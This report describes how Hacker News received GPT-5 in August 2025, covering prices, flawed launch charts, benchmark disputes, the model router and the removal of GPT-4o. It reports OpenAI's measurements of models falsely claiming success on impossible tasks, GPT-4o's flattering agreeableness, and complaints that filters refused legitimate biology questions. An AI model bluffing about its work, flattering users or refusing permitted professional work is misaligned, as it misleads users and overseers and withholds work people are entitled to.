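# How Hacker News Received GPT-5 in August 2025

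## The release and the first day's discussion

GPT-5 is a family of language models from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and programmers argued about it for days on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the investment firm Y Combinator. Reactions there were mixed, though one user of Tildes, a smaller forum, wrote in the thread *gpt 5 released* that people on Hacker News had been "roasting OpenAI" over the release. Much of the first day's praise and complaint was about the model's price, who could access it and what it refused to discuss, and had little to do with its intelligence.

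### How Hacker News works

Any user can submit a link, and other users can vote it up. Those votes, discounted as the link ages, largely determine its rank on the front page and so how many people see it. The resulting score, which the site calls points, measures attention rather than agreement with the linked page, since a reader may vote for an announcement just to keep the argument below it in view. Votes also help order the comments, but only a comment's writer can see its score.

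Users can also flag a post, and enough flags hide it. A moderator who writes as dang intervenes when discussions get heated. An open-source mirror of Hacker News called frontpage copied the main GPT-5 discussion about two hours after it began, and by then flags had hidden at least two comments. Dang had told the writer of one not to post that way "regardless of how idiotic other people are". When somebody hinted that a favourable reviewer had a conflict of interest, the user camgunz replied with the site's rule against insinuations of shilling. The rules are more about manners than opinions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was president of Y Combinator until 2019, yet harsh attacks on him remained in the copy.

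Most commenters who mentioned their work wrote software for a living. A synthetic biologist, a game-physics programmer and someone with a doctorate in aircraft design also took part. At least one OpenAI employee answered criticism.

### What OpenAI had led people to expect

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates GPT-4's release to March 2023, almost two and a half years before GPT-5's. OpenAI had released other models in between, but people had larger hopes for GPT-5, many of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Commenters in frontpage's copy quoted that definition on launch day, and og_kalu distinguished it from an agreement with Microsoft that sets a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

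Altman had encouraged hopes for GPT-5. At the start of 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". In a summer video, which the user davepeck quoted in the thread, he promised that GPT-5 could write "an entire computer program from scratch". On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. He then compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert and called it "a significant step along the path to AGI", according to press coverage relayed in *gpt 5 is out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day column, quotes him on the "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us" that heavy spending on computing power would bring.

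Some of Altman's statements gave reason to expect less. An experimental OpenAI model had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one commenter expected the same advance in GPT-5. As og_kalu pointed out in frontpage's copy, Altman had explicitly said that GPT-5 would not include it. Such caveats reached fewer people than the picture did. The user seydor thought the release was OK, "but i expected literally the Death Star".

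### What OpenAI released

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 replaced a menu of models with a single system. OpenAI's system card, which sets out the model's testing and safety measures, describes the parts in a passage that fidotron quoted in frontpage's copy: a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more time and computing power. Both free and paying users got GPT-5. *gpt 5 is out* noted that the $200-a-month Pro plan added unlimited use and a stronger version, GPT-5-pro. OpenAI removed older models from the menu at the same time, which caused a separate and angrier dispute.

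Developers could call GPT-5 from their own software through OpenAI's API, which offered three sizes of the model (regular, mini and nano) and four levels of reasoning effort. The regular model cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. jumploops worked out in frontpage's copy that Claude Opus 4.1, the top model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cost $15 and $75 for the same amounts.

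GPT-5 improved less in capability than in price. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software, it scored 74.9%, against 69.1% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 and 74.5% for Opus 4.1. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5 scored 52.8%. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that GPT-5 ranked first on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but scored 9.9% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, behind the 16% scored by Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

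In *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted the company's launch text, which said GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations. That is a much weaker claim than saying GPT-5 is like having an expert on call in every subject.

### The threads and what they can show

The main discussion, or launch thread, had 775 points when frontpage copied it. About 15 hours after posting, it had 1,700 points and 1,983 comments, according to *Hacker News Discussion Summary* (primaprashant, 2025), a GPT-5-written digest of the comments. Three more threads drew several hundred points each, but their counts date from six months later, so they are closer to final scores than the launch thread's.

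| Thread | Linked page and its date | Points | When counted | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5" | OpenAI's launch page, 7 August 2025 | 1,700 | About 15 hours after posting | primaprashant |
| "GPT-5: Key characteristics, pricing and system card" | Simon Willison's blog, 7 August 2025 | 643 | 7 February 2026 | frontpage |
| "GPT-5 for Developers" | OpenAI's page for developers, 7 August 2025 | 470 | 7 February 2026 | frontpage |
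| "The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers" | Simon Willison's blog, 8 August 2025 | 428 | 7 February 2026 | frontpage |

Two of the four threads discuss posts by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, so his relationship with OpenAI matters. Willison disclosed in the launch thread that he had been given preview access for a couple of weeks. He also appears in one of OpenAI's launch videos, where he admires the model's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, his usual informal test. Another user, collinmanderson, posted the link to the video in frontpage's copy. The user tuesdaynight still trusted Willison's opinions but described him as "now part of their marketing content" and hoped he would go on speaking his mind. He did so on at least one subject the next day, when he reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison,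 2025) widespread unhappiness among ChatGPT users at the loss of an older model.

These numbers can't be read as a poll, because commenters select themselves, and people with a grievance or a good joke have more reason to write than people who are mildly satisfied. A bigger problem for the first day is that many early commenters had not used GPT-5, which OpenAI was releasing in stages. Some were still watching the launch video, and others asked why the model was missing from their menus.

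Programmers are also not representative of ChatGPT's users. In frontpage's copy of the discussion, rrrrrrrrrrrryan argued that most users were on the free tier and had never had access to OpenAI's better models. An upgrade that looked small to a paying enthusiast could be big for them.

### Price and coding

Even people who liked little else about GPT-5 liked its price. In frontpage's copy of the thread, henriquegodoy called the presentation "rushed and underwhelming" but granted that the pricing was competitive. The user thegeomaster objected that GPT-5 cost more per output token than o3, which was only $8 per million. But GPT-5 could still cost less overall if it needed fewer tokens. Another user read from OpenAI's chart that o3 used about 14,000 tokens to reach 69% on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 used only about 4,000. At list prices, that output would cost roughly 11 cents with o3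 and 4 cents with GPT-5. In the thread on Willison's review, which frontpage also copied, hodgehog11 took the low price as a sign of fierce competition, reasoning that a company with a large lead would not need to charge so little.

The first comments on coding in the launch thread favoured Anthropic. The user atonse had stopped trying OpenAI's models, having found Claude so much better for daily work, and pawelduda agreed that Claude had been ahead for months. These comments are useful evidence of OpenAI's standing among programmers in August 2025, but they are almost no help in judging GPT-5. Atonse had not yet tried it and hoped it would help OpenAI catch up. The user 0xFEE1DEAD, who complained of syntax errors in OCaml, a less common programming language, was also describing earlier models.

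People who had used GPT-5 were often more positive about it. According to frontpage's copy, swyx, a writer on AI with early access, felt that the model was "using tools to think" rather than just using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been stuck on one of swyx's problems for a week. Given the same prompts, GPT-5 added logging to the program and found the fix from the output of a rerun. However, the review that swyx linked rated GPT-5 below the older GPT-4.5 at writing.

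Charlie Labs, a company with a few weeks' early access, ran a more orderly test, giving GPT-5 and Claude Code ten real issues from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and track bugs. In the developer thread, the company's abossy reported surprisingly large differences in GPT-5's favour and said that it stayed on track through tasks of 30 to 45 minutes, but admitted that ten issues made a small sample. RyanHamilton asked whether testers had signed a promise not to disparage the model, in which case readers would see only the successes. Abossy's colleague neom replied that OpenAI had approved nothing and that the company had not cherry-picked its results. This answered the question for Charlie Labs, but not another user's wider worry that harsh critics might lose their place on the next list of testers.

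By then ordinary users had begun to report their experiences, which were mixed. The user joshmlewis spent a few hours comparing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 and found that GPT-5 solved problems on which Claude kept failing. A programmer working in the language Elixir found GPT-5 worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at following plain instructions, such as not to nest modules. The two users had different codebases and editors and no common measure, so both reports can be accurate.

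OpenAI's published evidence on tool use also drew criticism. The company advertised a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a benchmark of tool calling, but croemer pointed out that GPT-5 did worse than o3 on the airline part. The OpenAI employee who had written that passage and made its graphs, tedsanders, replied in frontpage's copy that the airline test is graded against one reference solution, so a correct answer can score zero, while the telecom test is graded on the outcome. The employee also conceded that OpenAI highlights the tests that make it look good. The airline test's grading flaw is a fair reason to trust the telecom score more, but it would lower every model's airline score and does not by itself explain why GPT-5 scored below o3.

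### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The user modeless wrote in frontpage's copy that fewer hallucinations could be the biggest upgrade in the release, if the model cut them by 75% or more, as OpenAI's graphs suggested. Willison wrote in his review that he had not yet spotted one in his own use. The user nilsherzig replied that the same review showed GPT-5 sorting a table wrongly, which nilsherzig would count as a hallucination. Another commenter asked the model for their own biography and judged about 80% of it to be invented, including books they had never written. The commenter still thought things were improving, because earlier versions had described them as dead for a decade.

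OpenAI's launch broadcast included faulty charts and a mistaken explanation of how aeroplane wings work, which did not help the company's case for the model's accuracy. Those errors and one person's biography could not show how often the model was wrong, and OpenAI's graphs were still the only figures the first commenters had.

### Access and refusals

OpenAI's page described GPT-5 as "Available to everyone", but wgjordan found further down in frontpage's copy that the rollout would be gradual to keep the service stable. The delay annoyed paying customers most. One Pro subscriber, anonzzzies, followed the invitation to try the model, did not find it, and said they were done with OpenAI. Users of the code editor Cursor already had access.

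Developers who wanted to use GPT-5 through the API faced a more lasting obstacle. They had to verify their organisation with Persona, an outside identity service, by submitting an official identity document and a face scan. The low price mattered less to anyone unwilling to do this. According to jjani, OpenAI had introduced the check four months earlier for some uses, and no other model provider required one. The user sophia01 submitted a driving licence and selfies and still could not get in, but reported success a little later. AtNightWeCode got stuck in a loop on the verification page and vowed never to send OpenAI a selfie. One guess was that OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on GPT-5's output.

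Koeng, the synthetic biologist, made the sharpest complaint about safety measures. OpenAI had announced a "multilayered defense system for biology", and koeng expected it to make a bad situation worse, because existing models already refused many questions that came up in legitimate work. ComplexSystems asked whether OpenAI should then let a model teach anybody to make biological weapons. Koeng said yes, arguing that people should have access to knowledge and that knowing how to make a weapon is far from being able to make one. The user svara made a narrower, more defensible complaint: OpenAI should probably have a filter, but the current one was so crude that it fairly regularly blocked harmless professional questions. Both were describing refusals from before GPT-5. Another commenter reported that GPT-5 itself had ended a conversation over possible weapons applications, and that they had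 taken the work to other companies' models.

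## The errors in OpenAI's presentation

Many Hacker News users checked OpenAI's launch broadcast for errors that evening, which they could do without access to GPT-5. The broadcast included two bar charts whose bars did not match their numbers, and an explanation of how wings work that repeats a well-known mistake.

### The two charts

The first chart appeared about five minutes in and showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. According to a Bluesky post by Kellogg that day, GPT-5's bar had one segment labelled 52.8% "without thinking" (with its reasoning mode off) and a second that brought the total to 74.9%. The older reasoning model o3 was labelled 69.1%, and GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, was labelled 30.8%. But FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The 52.8% segment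 of GPT-5's bar was also taller than o3's 69.1% bar.

The labels were right, as they match the scores for GPT-5 and o3 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Only o3's bar was wrong, and the proportions fit that reading. Landymore wrote in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that the 52.8% segment looked nearly twice as tall as o3's bar, which is roughly the ratio of 52.8 to 30.8. At the correct height, o3's bar would have been only slightly shorter than GPT-5's, but on screen GPT-5's was almost two and a half times as tall.

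In frontpage's copy of the launch thread, nabla9 complained that OpenAI had made the bar 50% higher for a 5% improvement. Those figures, if anything, understated the distortion. The user swyx replied that OpenAI had already fixed the graph and that a simple error was not worth getting too upset about.

The second chart, shown half an hour into the presentation, was about deception. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that a reasoning model rewarded for completing tasks in training may learn to claim success when it has failed. To measure this, OpenAI gave the models impossible coding tasks and questions about images it had removed. When asked about the missing images, o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

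Under "coding deception", the chart listed GPT-5 at 50.0% and o3 at 47.4%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* estimated that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. OpenAI's corrected chart listed GPT-5 at 16.5%. Since 47.4 is almost three times 16.5, only GPT-5's label had been wrong. The user computomatic had reached much the same conclusion on the first evening, citing the 17% figure in OpenAI's system card.

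One commenter, p1necone, wondered whether OpenAI had meant taller bars to stand for less deception. JBiserkov ruled this out by pointing to the same slide, where the bar for 86.7% was taller than the one for 9%.

| Chart | Bar | Label in the broadcast | Height in the broadcast | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | About right | 74.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | About right | 52.8% |
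| SWE-bench Verified | o3 | 69.1% | Same as GPT-4o's 30.8% | 69.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 30.8% | About right | 30.8% |
| Coding deception | GPT-5 with thinking | 50.0% | About a third of o3's | 16.5% |
| Coding deception | o3 | 47.4% | About right | 47.4% |

Even by the corrected figure, GPT-5 was deceptive in about one in six of these coding tests, which were designed to elicit bluffing. In a sample of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI put the rate at 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning answers and 4.8% for o3's.

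### Vibechart

The charts soon got their own Hacker News thread when the user datadrivenangel submitted Vibechart, a one-page parody site with a chart whose bar heights did not match its numbers. The name plays on "vibe coding", slang for letting an AI write software and accepting the result without much checking. When marvinborner suggested adding the deception chart, datadrivenangel, evidently the site's maker, added it.

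The thread had 371 points after about two hours, according to frontpage's early copy. In a comment there, dmezzetti was impressed that it had "knocked GPT-5 from the top" of the front page. Frontpage's later copy shows 879 points, more than any other GPT-5 thread described above except the launch thread. It stayed on the front page for 14 hours even though users flagged it. The moderator dang guessed that they found it repetitive because there was already so much about GPT-5 there, and thought 14 hours was quite a lot for a joke site.

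Vibechart's page did not scroll on iPhones, so some visitors saw only an invented chart, without OpenAI's real one or any explanation. One of them, the user cpncrunch, could not understand why the site deserved the top spot on Hacker News for mocking what looked like an unintentional error.

Others argued about whether the error mattered at all. In the later copy, mrcwinn imagined a free technology that could improve health, productivity and science, released with one mistake on a chart, and asked where the community should focus its attention. The user ekianjo answered that the mistake might be a sign of other things rigged to look better than they were. That was a reasonable cause for suspicion, but people could test it by checking OpenAI's other figures, and most of the thread was jokes. The best of them was nabla9's, that this was what "eating your own dog food looks like when you are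 selling dog food". (In the software business, eating your own dog food means using your own product.)

### How the mistakes happened

In frontpage's copy, subtlesoftware offered the simplest explanation for the first chart, which was that somebody had duplicated GPT-4o's column for o3, changed the number and forgotten to change the height. This explains why the GPT-4o and o3 bars were exactly equal better than any other theory in the thread. A quick check would have missed the mistake, because o3's bar was lower than GPT-5's, as everyone expected.

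The user dragonwriter objected that nobody making a professional chart would draw bars and labels separately, since ordinary charting software produces both from the same data. But such software could not have produced this mistake, so the objection is evidence that OpenAI did not use it. Andrewstuart2 suspected that the company had avoided Excel to get better-looking slides and then run short of time.

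The error in the second chart is harder to explain. Before the correction was widely known, chilmers judged GPT-5's bar to be at about 15% and suggested that someone had typed 50 instead of 15. Another user objected that 1 and 0 are at opposite ends of the keyboard, and eagle2com replied that they are close together on a number pad. thek3nger thought a dictation error was more likely, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike. The true figure was 16.5, close to chilmers's estimate, but neither a typing slip nor a dictation error would easily turn 16.5 into 50.0. No commenter established how a correctly drawn bar got the wrong number.

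I_am_tiberius suspected pressure from above to make a small improvement look bigger, and datadrivenangel thought that two misleading charts in one presentation made the presenters hard to believe. The first error made GPT-5 look better, but the false label in the second made it look more deceptive than the model it was replacing. A company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to choose that number, or to print 69.1% on a bar shorter than the one for 52.8%. Charts meant to mislead usually start the axis above zero, which enlarges a difference without putting the bars in the wrong order. Still, the expectations of OpenAI's staff may have affected what they overlooked, as subtlesoftware implied.

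The most popular joke was that GPT-5 had made the charts. OpenAI had not said whether it had, according to Landymore. The only evidence that it did is that the charts were bad. On X, Altman called the mistake a "mega chart screwup" and asked when GPT-6 was coming. On Reddit, he said that staff had been working late and were very tired, and that "human error got in the way", VentureBeat reported. Altman had an obvious interest in clearing GPT-5, but someone copying columns in a hurry would explain the first chart well.

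OpenAI corrected its written post quickly. Kellogg noted on launch day that the first chart was already fixed. The video still showed the faulty charts, and PC Gamer took the company's decision to leave it on YouTube as a sign that it was not very bothered.

### Asking ChatGPT to find the mistake

The user qustrolabe was sure GPT-5 would have caught the errors. In frontpage's later copy, zmmmmm reported giving the deception chart to ChatGPT, running GPT-5, with the hint that it seemed to contain a mistake. ChatGPT picked out the right pair of bars but described them wrongly. Its answer was that o3's white bar was shorter than GPT-5's pink one "even though its percentage is slightly lower". The white bar was taller, as dpacmittal pointed out, and a shorter bar for a lower percentage would not have been a mistake anyway.

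At first zmmmmm took the answer as proof that OpenAI should have had ChatGPT review the slides. Another user asked whether it would have worked without the hint. Datadrivenangel had tried something similar with ChatGPT and Claude and needed several prompts, because both models began with general warnings about axes and missed the mismatch.

These informal trials are better evidence about the model than the charts are, because the faulty output was certainly the model's own, but there were only a couple of them. OpenAI's launch post had given "interpreting a chart" as an example of what GPT-5 could do more accurately. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, OpenAI reported 81.1% for GPT-5 and 78.6% for o3, so GPT-5 still got nearly one in five questions wrong.

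### The missing 23 tasks

The argument over SWE-bench Verified continued after o3's bar was fixed. GPT-5 had beaten o3, narrowly beaten Claude Opus 4.1 (74.5%), and scored well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which SiliconANGLE (2025) listed at 59.6%. But OpenAI disclosed in a note on its post that it had run only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. PC Gamer reported suspicions, which Elon Musk appeared to share, that OpenAI had left out inconvenient tasks to beat Anthropic's score.

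OpenAI's page for developers explains that the company left out the other 23 problems because their solutions did not reliably pass on its own computers, so a model could have failed them even with a correct solution. The page lists all 23. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out such tasks as fairly common. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, excludes 16 tasks for similar reasons. Anthropic had used 489 tasks for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but all 500 for later releases.

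The omission matters because GPT-5 led Opus 4.1 by only 0.4 percentage points, though it isn't evidence of cheating. GPT-5's score means it solved about 357 of 477 tasks. On the full set, it would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve about 16 of them to stay ahead of Opus 4.1, a slightly lower success rate than it managed on the rest. It might well have kept its lead, but nobody can tell from the published score.

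The two models were level on this test. A lead of two tasks would mean little even if both companies had run all 500, because the sampling error of a score like this is about two percentage points. OpenAI had also given GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly.

The comparison with o3 is sounder. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all its runs, so leaving out the other tasks cannot explain GPT-5's lead of 5.8 points. OpenAI's reported score for o3 came from a run without the extra prompt, but the company said it had tried the prompt with o3 and seen no benefit.

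OpenAI later gave a stronger reason to ignore small leads. Its *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of a February 2026 post, explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That comes to about 80 tasks, compared with the two that separated GPT-5 from Opus 4.1. Some of the problems and solutions had also appeared in models' training data. Commenters counting the 23 missing tasks in August 2025 could not have known how many of the remaining ones were faulty.

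### The wing demonstration

In one of its first demonstrations, OpenAI asked GPT-5 to explain the Bernoulli effect, the link between faster flow and lower pressure in a fluid, and to build an interactive simulation of it. GPT-5 used an aeroplane wing as its example. In its explanation, the top of the wing is more curved than the bottom, so air going over the top has farther to travel "in the same amount of time" and must move faster. The pressure of that air therefore falls, and the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up.

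The explanation is right that air moves faster over the top of a lifting wing and that the pressure there is lower. But the reason it gives for the higher speed is wrong, a mistake physicists call the equal transit time fallacy. Two bits of air that separate at the front of the wing don't have to meet again at the back. The air on top gets there first, so it is moving even faster than the fallacy predicts.

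A flat plate tilted into the wind produces lift, but the fallacy implies that it couldn't, because the distance is the same on both sides. A better short explanation is that a wing turns air downwards, and the pressure differences that bend the flow also push the wing up.

Commenters in the launch thread recognised the fallacy at once. One linked to a Cambridge University article debunking it and found it very strange to open with a mistake while calling the model PhD-level. Another had seen the same explanation in textbooks for 16-year-olds. Altman had promised "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (quoted in Keegan, *GPT-5*). A third commenter wrote that nobody would have cared if OpenAI had instead compared GPT-5 to an enthusiastic school pupil with a few hours to search Google.

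Some people defended the answer as correct but simplified, the kind of thing an expert in fluid dynamics might tell a room full of children. This defence is weak because GPT-5 added a false premise that it did not need, rather than just leaving out detail. The explanation would have been shorter and true if it had included only the fact that air moves faster over the top of the wing. In the Vibechart thread, sensanaty was dismayed that people were excusing the mistake, since a student who asks how planes fly would come away believing a myth.

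The demonstration reflects badly on both the model and OpenAI's checking. OpenAI's staff chose the topic, and anyone who knew the subject would have looked for this fallacy first. TheAceOfHearts cited it along with the charts, in frontpage's later copy, as a sign that the team had not reviewed every detail. But GPT-5 wrote the explanation, and it repeated a popular error with complete confidence. One commenter thought the topic was an ideal trick question for a language model, because so much of what people have written about wings is wrong. The commenter had at first assumed that OpenAI picked it to show that GPT-5 knew better.

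OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on two sets of fact-seeking questions. One wrong answer does not refute that, but it suggests that such a test could miss common misconceptions. OpenAI had another language model grade the answers by looking facts up on the web, where the equal transit time story is easy to find.

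## The router, the removal of GPT-4o and its return

Before GPT-5, paying ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. GPT-4o answered at once and o4-mini was a reasoning model, but the names didn't make that difference clear. In frontpage's copy of a thread from January 2026, jedbrooke was still wondering whether OpenAI had meant to confuse people. Willison called the menu notoriously bad and wrote that many users had stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and missed a year of improvements. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that chose the model for them. OpenAI removed the old models the same day, without notice, and about a day later promised to bring back GPT-4o.

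### How the router worked

According to OpenAI's launch post, the router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for instance by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI said it would keep training the router on how often users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. People who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models.

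Paying users could skip the router by picking GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI moved existing conversations to new models according to a list in its release notes, and Willison copied the list.

| Removed model | Reasoning model? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | No | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | GPT-5 |
| o4-mini and o4-mini-high | Yes | GPT-5 |
| o3 | Yes | GPT-5 Thinking |
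| o3-pro | Yes | GPT-5 Pro (Pro and Team plans only) |

"GPT-5" in the last column means GPT-5 with the router choosing whether to use reasoning. People who had relied on o4-mini for reasoning now got it only when the router selected it, unless they switched to GPT-5 Thinking manually.

The choice of model affected the results of a popular test that week. People asked GPT-5 how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry", and some got a wrong answer. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so a word's spelling isn't directly part of their input. A reasoning model can write the word out letter by letter and count before it answers, but a fast model usually answers straight away. One Hacker News commenter tried the question through the API, which has no router, and could reproduce the mistake only with the fast model. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the reasoning models,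 got it right.

The same product could therefore look hopeless to one person and competent to another. In frontpage's copy of the thread on Willison's post, techpineapple at first assumed that the people reporting the blueberry failure were "haters", because GPT-5 passed on the first attempt, but then found mistakes with other variations. Routing was one possible cause. Another, as seba_dos1 explained there, was that language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question differently twice.

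### Cost, control and the loss of o3

Some commenters doubted that there was a new model behind the router. In frontpage's copy, Rodmine described GPT-5 as "4o with an automatic model picker", and AndrewKemendo argued that OpenAI had merely renamed GPT-4o. Willison, who comments as simonw, replied that OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for both the routing system in ChatGPT and a new model that developers could call directly. The new model could take in 400,000 tokens at once, compared with GPT-4o's 128,000, and its training data ended a year later. Those figures were for the reasoning model, so they did not settle what the fast model was. famouswaffles answered that question better by pointing out that OpenAI's system card described the fast model as GPT-4o's successor. But people who complained that GPT-5 wasn't really "unified" had a point, because the models were still separate behind the combined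 menu.

The suspicion of hidden cost-cutting is harder to judge. The user andy99 wondered whether OpenAI had dropped the older models because GPT-5 was cheaper to run, and dragonwriter replied that the API's prices supported this. GPT-5 was cheaper for developers than the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15. But o3's output was cheaper than GPT-5's, so the prices did not support the claim for that model.

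Other commenters discussed whether the saving came from hardware. A model has to stay loaded in memory to answer quickly, even when few people are using it, so pphysch reasoned that OpenAI would want as many users as possible on as few models as possible. The user saurik objected that, unless demand swung sharply between models during the day, keeping an extra model loaded would waste only about one computer, which is trivial for a company with hundreds of thousands of them. Neither knew how OpenAI's servers were set up. Altman did confirm a few days later that GPT-4.5 was restricted partly because "it costs a lot of GPUs".

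Programmers had a more practical objection to the router. Espressosaurus had used o3 for hard, self-contained problems that could take it 15 minutes, o4-mini for everyday coding, and o4-mini-high when o4-mini failed. The router replaced these choices with an automatic guess about which model to use. Willison passed on advice to add "think harder" to a prompt, which CodingJeebus said "feels like an absurd hack". Another user thought anything people needed several times a day should be a button. Many of these commenters didn't much miss GPT-4o, but oh_my_goodness found it "inconvenient to lose o3 with no warning".

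The best defence of the router was that most people did not want to choose a model. One commenter in another Hacker News thread liked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but found it very slow, and thought good routing could give people its quality on hard questions and GPT-4o's speed on the rest. Willison agreed that the idea sounded great on paper, but he could already see that it made answers less predictable for experienced users.

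Developers using the API kept all the old models. To andy99, learning this made the removal seem "much less a big deal", since companies would not have to retest their software. But nickthegreek described colleagues with no technical training who had spent absurd amounts of time adjusting custom GPTs, small assistants built inside ChatGPT, which would now behave differently. Ordinary users could also turn to the API, but its standard GPT-4o was not the version in ChatGPT, according to an explanation by Willison that frontpage copied. Developers could call the ChatGPT version under another name. The user rpeden did so through a separate chat program, and found this somewhat worse than ChatGPT because the program had no memory of earlier conversations.

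### The fault on launch day

On 8 August, Altman gave a reason for some of the bad first impressions. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the "autoswitcher" was out of action "for a chunk of the day" on 7 August, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also said OpenAI was changing how the router chose models so that people would get the right one more often. He did not say what had broken, exactly how long the outage lasted, or how many messages it affected.

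When resource_waste cancelled a subscription and called GPT-5 a budget model, Willison suggested in frontpage's copy that the router might have sent their questions to the weaker version. joshstrange thought it just as possible that OpenAI had set the router to save money and was now calling that a bug. Altman's post is consistent with this. OpenAI changed how the router made decisions separately from repairing it, so the company evidently thought the router needed adjusting even when it worked.

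A broken router also could not explain complaints from people who had selected GPT-5 Thinking themselves. The user faizshah photographed a card from a board game and asked whether its "draw 1 card" power meant drawing only from the deck. GPT-5 Thinking replied that the card was from the Wingspan deck. According to faizshah, o3 would never have misread the question that way. Another user, jjani, had a similar experience with a question about software design and suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to follow instructions too literally. SomewhatLikely was disappointed by short answers at first, but after asking for complete ones found that GPT-5 Thinking compared well with o3.

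### Friends and therapists

Many people in the thread were less troubled by the loss of GPT-4o than by how much other people minded. GPT-4o was warm, chatty and often flattering, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in April 2025 for being too agreeable. GPT-5 was more abrupt. In frontpage's copy of the thread, corysama described the mood on Reddit as disappointment that the new model tended to give quick answers rather than hold long conversations. jelder replied that this was good "because these things make bad friends and worse therapists."

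The argument that followed was one of the longest in the thread. moralestapia asked why it was anyone else's problem if a chatbot helped somebody, and chowells answered that people are easily fooled into thinking something harmful is helping them. TimTheTinker expanded on this, arguing that conversation makes people feel that whoever is talking to them has thought about their situation and cares about it, and that this feeling can persist even in people who know how a language model works. TimTheTinker thought the worst effect was that people in trouble might turn to a chatbot before their family and friends.

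MattGaiser thought a chatbot was more trustworthy than most people because it would not leave, judge, get tired or want anything in return. But the company running the chatbot had just shown that it could take it away overnight. Another objection came from pmarreck, who said that caring about someone means more than not hurting them. Yet pmarreck, who was unemployed and looking after a four-year-old, also called ChatGPT a lifeline and later wrote, "I know it doesn't think per se, but I enjoy the illusion."

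On therapy, quantummagic linked to three publications as evidence that the question was still open. The user fwip went through them and reported that one showed only that patients could not reliably tell a chatbot's single messages from a therapist's, another was a guide to using AI in therapy, and the third found chatbots measurably worse than human therapists. This was the most careful use of evidence in the argument, but it did not answer quantummagic's other point, that much of the benefit of therapy comes from putting one's own problems into words, so a mediocre listener might still help. davorak noted that being worse than a therapist is not the same as being worse than nothing. SketchySeaBeast replied that a chatbot that agrees with everything could sometimes be worse than nothing.

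Dcrazy wrote that, on an optimistic view, more training might fix the bad advice. But dcrazy argued that nobody could tell when a model had become good enough, and that a patient could not sue a model for negligence as they could a doctor.

Several people linked to a Reddit forum for users with AI boyfriends, and the responses included "terrifying", "sad and cringe" and doubt that it could be real. The user foxglacier compared these reactions to how people had looked down on online friendships in the 1990s. Rpeden was appalled by the lack of sympathy and also had a complaint unrelated to loneliness. In interactive adventure stories, GPT-4o had kept details about characters consistent for dozens of messages, but GPT-5 mixed them up after a couple.

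The anger on Reddit was more personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a newsletter column from that week, quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, cites a Japanese user who had cried all morning. People on Hacker News mostly discussed such users as observers, and usually had the most extreme examples in mind.

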